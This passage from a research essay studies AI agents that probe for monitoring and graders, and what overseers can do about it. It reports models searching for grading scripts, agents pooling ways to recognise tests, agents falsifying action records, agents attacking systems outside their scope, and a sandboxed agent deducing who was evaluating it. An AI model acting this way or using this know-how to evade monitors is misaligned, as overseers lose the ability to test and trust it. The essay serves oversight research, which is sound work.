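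The researchers had the agents' posts but not their private reasoning, so they can't tell whether the agents thought about who might be watching. They also don't know whether the tasks were part of training or testing. The agents' use of a public site suggests that hiding wasn't a priority, but they may have had few other places to write.

### Searching for the grading script

Some models look for the script that grades them without help from other agents. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described an experimental OpenAI model that searched the files it was working on for its grading script, using likely names such as "grader.py". He said the model did this "quite regularly" but gave no rate.

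He gave rates only for evaluation awareness. The share of samples in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment rose from 2% early in a training run to 20.6% late in it. These figures don't measure how often the model looked for the grader.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied the same training run, a part of o3's training that came before any safety training. They found that as training went on, the model searched more often for an assumed grader and reasoned more often about rewards and oversight. Training that rewards high scores may therefore teach models to look into how scores are computed, even if nobody intends it.

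How much the model reasoned about the evaluation also depended on its incentives. In one version of a test, the researchers told it that a high score would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. In another, a low score would block deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly during training only in the first version. This fits the prediction that agents seek information when they can gain from having it, although the model only reasoned about the evaluation and gave up nothing to investigate it.

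More reasoning about oversight didn't reliably lead to better or worse behaviour. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, it reasoned increasingly about oversight during training, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it started.

Hobbhahn reported more direct evidence that awareness of being tested can affect behaviour. o3 acted covertly more often when researchers removed the passages in which it recognised a test, and less often when they inserted such passages. However, the researchers supplied or removed the belief themselves. Nobody has yet shown, in one experiment, a model searching for a monitor and then behaving differently because of what it found.

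### What outside testers said about GPT-6 Astra

Outside testers have found that recent OpenAI models often suspect they are being tested. METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol. METR warned that if later models misbehaved much less, the reason might be that they had learned to evade detection.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a statement from Apollo Research, an outside tester. Apollo found that at the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra said it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct it observed were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because of this awareness and the short time it had for testing.

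The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in simulated hacking exercises, where it sometimes attacked software outside the scope of its task. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulation. AISI said it was unclear how much this affected Astra's behavior. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the results would be much weaker evidence of danger in real use. But AISI noted that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their scope.

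These findings are about recognition. The testers don't report that Astra took extra steps to find out whether a monitor was present.

OpenAI uses "metagaming" for any reasoning by a model about grading, rewards or monitoring, and "oversight gaming" for cases in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. It uses another AI model to identify these cases from the reasoning, but acknowledges that this can't prove what caused the behaviour.

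In a comparison on about 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra voiced suspicion of a test in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. Astra had 53% fewer instances of serious misconduct than Sol, and still had about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had voiced suspicion. This is somewhat reassuring because it means voiced suspicion doesn't explain the improvement, though unspoken suspicion might.

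### Why sharing makes probing cheaper

An agent working alone has to pay for everything it learns, but agents that communicate can split the cost. Suppose it costs a to work out how to recognise monitoring, and b to use that knowledge on each occasion. If N agents share the first cost equally and each faces one occasion, a look costs each of them

k = a/N + b.

This example uses illustrative numbers: a = 200, b = 1, and the usual gain of 10 and penalty of 90. A single agent would have to pay 201 to look, so it never does, and monitoring 10% of occasions is enough to deter it. Once more than 25 agents share the cost, a look costs each of them less than 9, and a 10% rate no longer deters them. With 1,200 agents, the number on the July message board, a look costs each about 1.2, and full compliance requires monitoring 88% of occasions.

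The required rate can't rise above 90% in this example, regardless of the number of agents, because each agent still loses 1 by looking. Sharing therefore helps most with facts that are the same for every agent. The method for generating flags worked on every ExploitGym task, so once one agent had found it, the others could use it with little extra effort. If an overseer decides independently whether to monitor each run, learning that one run was monitored doesn't help agents in other runs. A shared method for recognising monitoring would still help them, so the overseer should also change whatever reveals the monitoring.

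A message board also preserves an agent's findings after the agent is gone. About ten hours after the July board started, its founder handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget. OpenAI had erased an earlier board on 6 July by replacing the server, but agents had built the July board by the evening of 8 July.

Wijk and colleagues found little sign of free-riding, which would normally limit this kind of sharing because each self-interested agent would rather wait for another to sacrifice its run. The coordinators also reduced the total expected loss by recruiting agents that were unlikely to pass their tasks. If passing a task is worth 10, an agent with a 50% chance of passing gives up an expected 5 by sacrificing its run, while one with a 2% chance gives up 0.2.

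Mistakes spread among the agents as easily as discoveries, including the mistaken belief that a scorer read their transcripts. An overseer might try to exploit this by planting false findings, but the agents had begun to protect themselves against impostors. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 of them had published cryptographic keys, which they used to sign 429 messages.

Communication also makes probing easier to notice. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the software server caused an outage, which led OpenAI to open a security investigation. Anyone could see the wiki posts. In the earlier model, sharing lowers the cost of a look but raises q, the chance that the overseer notices it. OpenAI lost much of the advantage of easier detection when it restarted the experiments on 7 July with a server through which agents could still communicate.

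## Restricting what an AI agent can inspect in its execution environment

An overseer mostly controls an AI agent's execution environment, meaning the files, processes, network and tools around it. By limiting what the agent can inspect there, the overseer can make it harder for the agent to probe for monitoring. The overseer can also make probes uninformative by ensuring that monitored and unmonitored runs look the same.

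In the three-option game, making probes uninformative works better than raising their cost. With the usual gain and penalty, doubling the cost of a perfect probe from 2 to 4 lowers the required monitoring rate only from 80% to 60%. A cost of 9 lowers it to 10%, but if the gain and the penalty then both grow tenfold, the required rate rises to 91%. Agents can also split the cost, as they did on the July message board.

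An uninformative probe is worthless at any price. The required rate is 10% even if the probe is free, and it stays there if the stakes grow tenfold or a thousand agents share their results. The next table shows what partial success is worth. It assumes a free probe that is equally accurate on monitored and unmonitored occasions. (This and the other worked numbers below are original calculations.)

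| Accuracy of a free probe | Required monitoring rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 75% | 25% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 10% |

The overseer can therefore leave some clues in place, but the number matters. An agent that found 25 independent clues, each right 60% of the time, and went with the majority would be right about 85% of the time. The required rate would then be 39%.

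Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, gives a general version of this argument. Let I be the information that an agent's observations carry about whether it is in a test, in the same units as the entropy used earlier, and let B be the largest loss it can cause. The average loss in real use can then differ from the average loss in tests by at most

B√(2I).

To keep the difference below 10% of B, I has to be below 0.005, which is less than 1% of the 0.69 that an agent gains by going from complete uncertainty to certainty. An agent with that little information would guess right about 55% of the time.

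The formula works when tests and real use are equally likely, but can set the limit too low otherwise. If only 10% of runs are tests, the formula gives a limit of 0.81B, but an agent that knows exactly which runs are tests can create a difference of B. Santos-Grueiro also describes measuring I as generally intractable for long interactions.

### What OpenClaw learned inside a sandbox

A 2026 experiment by the UK's AISI suggests that removing the clues is hard. It used OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform that acts as a personal assistant through chat apps (IMDA, *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw*, 2026). AISI ran OpenClaw in a sandbox and prompted it to learn as much as it could about how and why it was there (AISI, *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*). AISI blocked access to outside networks, except through internal proxies that connected the agent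 to language models.

The agent identified AISI by name and inferred the full name of the employee running it from a username in the network settings. It also identified the cloud provider and hardware, and worked out how AISI routes and authenticates requests to models. One request returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, which the agent used to reconstruct an accurate timeline of some of AISI's research. It concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation.

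*How OpenClaw Escaped Its Sandbox Without Escaping* (Pignati, 2026) describes how AISI tried to harden the sandbox after each round. AISI added a proxy that kept real credentials and internal names away from the agent, blocked connections that bypassed the proxy, and limited the kinds of request the agent could send. The agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information without breaking out of the sandbox, mostly by reading what was already within its reach.

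AISI told OpenClaw to inspect its environment, so the experiment is good evidence of what an agent can find, but it doesn't show that an agent would look without being prompted. The agent also had no rule to break, so the experiment didn't test whether it would have used the information to misbehave.

Most of the details the agent found applied to the whole research platform, so these details revealed a test only because AISI used the platform for testing. If AISI had also done ordinary work there, its name in the network settings would have been much weaker evidence that a particular run was a test.

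AISI warns that removing detail from an environment may not hide a test, because an agent can infer from an empty environment that it is being tested. An overseer that restricts what the agent can inspect only during tests may therefore make them easier to recognise. To avoid this, the overseer has to apply the same restrictions to real work, which may make the agent less useful, or fill the test environment with realistic detail, which takes effort.

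### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access it needs for its task. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes three levels of access: reading files and logs, editing and running code inside a sandbox, and full access to things like networks and passwords. A person has to approve actions at the third level because their effects can reach beyond the sandbox.

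These levels rank actions by the damage they can do, but most probes only read something, so an agent at the lowest level could still make them. To limit probing, the overseer has to restrict what the agent can read as well as what it can change.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested such restrictions on 13 models. The agents did multi-step jobs such as cleaning data and searching logs, and could take shortcuts such as copying answers from a leftover file. Thaman tested four measures separately and then together.

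| Measure | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomised file names or intermediate values | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% |
| Isolated grader, strict format checks and protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The agents completed 83.2% of tasks without the measures and 82.8% with all four, a difference that could easily be chance. This is encouraging, but some of the fall in shortcuts is automatic, since an agent can't copy answers from a file that has been removed. The benchmark measured shortcuts rather than attempts to detect monitoring, and the instructions never mentioned monitoring.

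Restriction may also hinder agents more in other work than it did in these tasks. Thaman could list the files each task required, so the agents lost nothing they needed. Someone who asks an agent to find out why a server keeps crashing can't list the necessary files in advance, because the cause may be in a log that nobody thought to include. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that removing tools can make agents less useful. No published work appears to measure how much debugging ability agents lose when they can't inspect their environment. Letting the agent request files, as suggested earlier for honest agents that need to probe, could reduce the loss.

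### Keeping graders and records out of reach

An agent can't read or alter a grader that runs where it has no access. AISI explains that its testing software, Inspect, runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trains groups of agents, assumes that they will use any capability the environment gives them. It keeps the reference answers on a separate server and puts the hidden tests in the sandbox only when it grades a submission. It also records every tool call in a log outside the sandbox, which would have been useful in July, when some agents falsified the records of their actions.

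Moving the grader creates a new risk, because grading a program usually means running it. *Avalon-M1* points out that if its server did the grading, the agents' code would have network access and run beside the reference answers. *AgentDiscover* (2026) deals with this by copying the agent's program into a separate grading container, which in most configurations has no network access.

An overseer may not need to hide how it scores agents if its grader is hard to exploit. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) used a weaker AI model to attack and repair graders repeatedly, then tested 102 tasks against three stronger models. The repairs substantially reduced successful attacks even when the attackers could read the grader's code, and legitimate solutions still passed.

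Running the grader separately doesn't stop agents from looking for information about it. In July, agents that couldn't observe OpenAI's scorer looked for information about it elsewhere, including at Hugging Face. Isolation also makes it harder for honest agents to find their mistakes, because they see only "failed" instead of the test results.

### Recording without giving feedback

Monitoring can affect an agent in ways that let the agent detect it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, November 2026) proposes "silent monitoring" to prevent this. A monitor outside the sandbox records the agent's actions, tool calls and network activity through a one-way channel. The monitor doesn't question the agent, change its inputs or rewards, or store findings where the agent could read them. The findings go to human evaluators, who can watch more closely or stop the run.

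Lu doesn't report any measurements, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The monitoring requires computing, storage and evaluators' time. Because its findings are hidden from the agent, they can't correct the agent while it works, so separate controls have to stop anything that could affect real systems. Lu acknowledges that the agent may still notice the monitoring.

Silent recording is much more effective if the overseer records every run and randomly chooses which ones to review afterwards. No probe during a run can then reveal whether that run will be reviewed, because the overseer hasn't decided yet. This holds even if the agent knows that every run is recorded and that the overseer reviews one in ten. The theory recommends this combination of an open policy and a secret draw.

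Reviewing the agent's actions later works only if a violation leaves a trace in the record and the overseer can still impose a penalty. A later review also can't block a harmful action as it happens. If a deleted database can't be restored, the threat of review has to be enough to stop the agent from deleting it.

### Making tests look like real use

Before release, there is no real run to record, so the evaluator has to build one that the agent can't tell from real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tried to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They started from Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the users and simulates the tools around the model under test, and added Claude Code's tools and a detailed set of instructions. They then asked models to distinguish the simulated runs from records of AISI staff using the real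 Claude Code.

On ordinary coding tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time and most did no better than chance. If an agent had a free probe with 62% accuracy, the required monitoring rate would rise only from 10% to 15%. But the models could recognise tests that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, because the task itself was a clue, which a more realistic environment doesn't remove.

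Souly and colleagues argue that such clues matter less if the same tasks also occur in real use, because the agent would be just as suspicious there. This is right, but it limits what evaluators can do about tests of rare, high-stakes situations, because they can't make a request to retrain a company's main AI model look routine to an agent that never gets such requests in real use.

Newer models seem harder to fool. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) showed models a test and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the test half the time. Running the test inside a real coding agent's software raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the test from 9% to 21%, but raised it to only 2–3% for four other models, including Claude Opus 4.8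 and GPT-5.5.

They also had a copy of the model under test criticise each simulated message and choose the most realistic version. In a broader set of tests, this raised the share from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The models were asked to compare complete transcripts, so these figures probably overstate how easily an agent would recognise a test while working on it. Even so, 7% is far below the 50% expected from guessing.

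Making the tests more realistic took about as much computing as lengthening each one from 30 turns to 235. It also made them drift from what they were meant to examine, because a realistic conversation seldom leads straight to an opportunity for misconduct. But in the more realistic tests, Sonnet 4.6 sometimes went along with harmful requests that were part of routine work, although it refused in the original tests, where the harm was explicit.

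In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues at OpenAI avoided much of the need to imitate real use by having a new model write the next reply in anonymised ChatGPT conversations. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled 98.9–100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It labelled at most about 14% of the simulated conversations as tests, or 2.6 times the rate for real ones.

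The method's forecasts were usually useful but sometimes badly wrong. It predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, but the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system. Old conversations also can't contain situations that arise only once a model has new abilities, and a sample of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million.

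Developers could instead train the agent to ignore the clues. Santos-Grueiro trained two small models so that a simple classifier could not easily use their internal activity to identify which of two contexts they were in. This suppressed context-dependent misbehaviour, with no measurable loss on the paper's narrow tests of usefulness. But in some cases the classifier could still identify the context after the misbehaviour had stopped, and more training pressure sometimes brought the misbehaviour back. Santos-Grueiro cautions that removing context indiscriminately could damage information the model needs for its work.

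### Varying the tests

An agent that learns to recognise one test can recognise every test that looks the same, so varying the tests makes each discovery less reusable. In the earlier example, 1,200 agents shared the cost of learning to recognise monitoring, and full compliance required monitoring 88% of occasions. If the overseer used ten versions of the environment with no clue in common, only 120 agents could share each discovery. Looking would then cost each agent about 2.7, and the required monitoring rate would fall to 73%. With 48 versions, it would fall to 10%.

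Superficial changes won't stop an agent from recognising tests. Randomising file names or intermediate values had the smallest effect of Thaman's four measures, cutting shortcuts by a fifth. Tests with different file names may still share a network setting that identifies them all as tests. Souly and colleagues varied more substantial features, including the purpose of the research, the agent's role in it, and whether the agent worked alone or with a user.

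Varying the scenario makes results harder to compare and requires more runs, since each version needs enough runs to give a reliable rate. But it can also reveal effects that a single scenario couldn't. Souly and colleagues found, for example, that the purpose of the research largely determined whether two of the Claude models refused to help.

### Holding back irreversible actions

The most realistic test would let the agent act on live systems, but then any harm it did would be real. In July 2026, AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 runs of two hacking exercises, according to an incident report quoted by Willison (2026). The agents used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The agents targeted real people and organisations, but their attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

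Evaluators can instead let the agent attempt such actions and simulate the results. Williams and colleagues tested this with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using the company's coding agent, Codex. A second AI model simulated the response to each tool call, with help from the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. The researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it.

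That is almost indistinguishable, at least to GPT-5.4, the judge. A more capable model might notice more, and the comparison covered only the last turn of each session. The method also requires detailed records of real work, which outside evaluators rarely have, and it becomes less reliable when the new agent does something absent from the records.

A poor simulation can make an agent look safer than it is. *SayDo* (2026) tested models controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the danger may have been most obvious in the tasks that made the model suspicious. In one episode, the model decided that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, then followed the unsafe instruction.

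### When restriction is worth its cost

Restricting what the agent can inspect is an alternative to monitoring it more often. Suppose each check lowers the overseer's payoff by 2, as before, and the overseer can commit to a monitoring rate. Let r be the average amount by which restriction lowers that payoff per occasion, including the loss from any work the agent can no longer do.

| Approach | Monitoring rate | Cost per occasion |
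|---|---|---|
| Random checks, perfect probe costs 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| Random checks, restriction makes probes uninformative | 10% | 0.2 + r |
| Check every occasion | 100% | 2.0 |

Restriction is the cheapest approach if r is below 1.4. If probing costs the agent almost nothing, as OpenClaw's success suggests, random checks without restriction cost nearly 2, and restriction is worthwhile for r up to about 1.8.

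The value of lost work can easily exceed this saving. If a completed task is worth 50, each percentage-point drop in the success rate loses an average of 0.5 per task attempted. A drop of 0.4 points, as in Thaman's experiment, would lose 0.2, so restriction would be well worthwhile. If a debugging agent's success rate fell by 10 percentage points because it couldn't read the logs, the loss would be 5, and the overseer would do better to give it the logs and check everything.

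Checking every run is also the better policy when each check costs little. An AI monitor that read every transcript for 0.1 would cost less than hidden checks by people, even if restricting what the agent can inspect cost nothing. With a penalty of 90, a monitor that catches only one violation in ten is enough to deter the agent, as long as the agent can't predict which ones it will miss. But if the agent can find a kind of violation that the monitor always misses, it can commit that kind without being caught. The overseer should therefore restrict the agent's access to the monitor's instructions and its ability to practise against the monitor, even when the monitor checks every run.

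Visible monitoring is most efficient when a few recognisable actions, such as making payments or publishing software, could do most of the harm. Suppose 5% of actions could do harm of 40, and a violation in any other action does harm of 0.1. Visibly checking every dangerous action takes effort equivalent to 0.1 of harm per action, averaged over all actions, and violations among the rest add at most another 0.1. The overseer doesn't have to disguise anything, and it can correct the agent immediately. But good behaviour at visible checks is no evidence of how the agent behaves elsewhere, so an evaluator who wants to know that still has to hide which runs it will examine.
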